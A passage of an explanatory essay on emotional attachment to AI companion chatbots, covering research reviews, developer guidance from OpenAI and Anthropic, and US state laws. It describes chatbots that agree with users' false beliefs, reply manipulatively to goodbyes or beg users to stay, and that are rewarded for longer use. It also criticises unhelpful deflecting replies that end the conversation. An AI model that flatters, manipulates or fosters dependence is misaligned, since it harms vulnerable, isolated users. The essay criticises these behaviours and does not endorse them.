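Researchers disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the review found people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had already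 questioned the idea of ChatGPT addiction.

In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) distinguishes attachment from dependence. Attachment means that the chatbot matters to someone emotionally, while dependence requires impaired control or harm to the person's life. If the user with the dog wrote to a chatbot every evening for a month, that alone wouldn't be dependence. It might be if they kept trying to stop and couldn't, or had started turning down friends' invitations so they could stay home and chat with it.

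Yan reviewed 51 papers, 22 of which had direct evidence on how people use chatbots and what factors correlate with that use. None of the 22 could support a firm causal claim. Higher dependence scores were associated with loneliness, depression and social anxiety, mostly in surveys that measured everything at a single point in time. A few stronger studies reported short-term drops in loneliness. Yan selected and assessed the papers alone and didn't keep full records of the search, so another reviewer might have chosen a somewhat different set.

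People may be strongly attached to AI companions even if the evidence that they are addicted is weak. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. People also grieve for things they weren't addicted to, so this is better evidence of attachment than of dependence. It does show that a company can hurt its users by changing a product they have come to rely on.

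Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that people who take every problem to an AI may not learn to handle problems themselves, which he calls "emotional offloading". Loneliness also motivates people to seek company, and a chatbot could remove that motivation without providing company. These effects are plausible, particularly for adolescents, but testing them properly would take years of follow-up.

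### What developers and lawmakers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be warm, and both have published guidance on agreement and reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the new guidance, when users show signs of delusion or mania, models should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing the beliefs. OpenAI also added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model.

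Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support to people who rely on it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion.

These are sensible aims. The good safety scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are consistent with the guidance on delusions. Reliance is harder to check because no single reply shows whether a user is becoming isolated.

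Laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and crises. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if users could reasonably mistake it for a human and, every three hours, remind those they know are minors to take a break.

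These rules would do little about the problems described above. People can feel heard by a chatbot, and presumably come to depend on one, while knowing it is not human. Most conversations end long before the three-hour reminder. As enacted, neither law has a specific rule about how a chatbot should respond to a goodbye or about agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and sent them to its technology commission for study. The commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (JCOTS, 2026) recommends that lawmakers focus on design features more than content, require transparency and review the effects of any law they pass. A rule against manipulative replies to users' goodbyes would fit this approach, because a regulator could test for them much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

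### People with nobody else to talk to

Defenders of supportive chatbots can reply that critics should compare them with the support users would otherwise have. Most people say they would rather have empathy from a human, but some don't have that choice. For someone awake at 3 a.m. with no close friends or therapist, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no support at all. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of the adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help.

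Some isolated people have no one they trust to talk to, which is a good reason to make supportive chatbots available and to avoid safety rules that leave these people with nothing. When someone has just explained that they have no one, advising them to talk to someone they trust is useless, and ending the conversation there protects the chatbot's developer more than the user.

But the reply doesn't justify the third premise. Someone with no friends also has nobody to tell them that their colleagues probably aren't plotting, or that it's late and they should go to bed. A chatbot that agrees with everything, or begs them to stay, is therefore more dangerous to them than to someone with a busy social life. They need it to be accurate and easy to leave at least as much as they need it to be kind.

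A chatbot can also help people find company. The Association for Psychological Science describes ElliQ, a companion robot for people at risk of loneliness, which prompts them to contact friends and family and keep up their social routines. Similarly, a chatbot might ask the user with the dog, a few weeks later, whether anyone else used to walk with them in the evenings. The answer could lead the user to talk to the chatbot less, which would count as a failure if the chatbot were rewarded for longer use.
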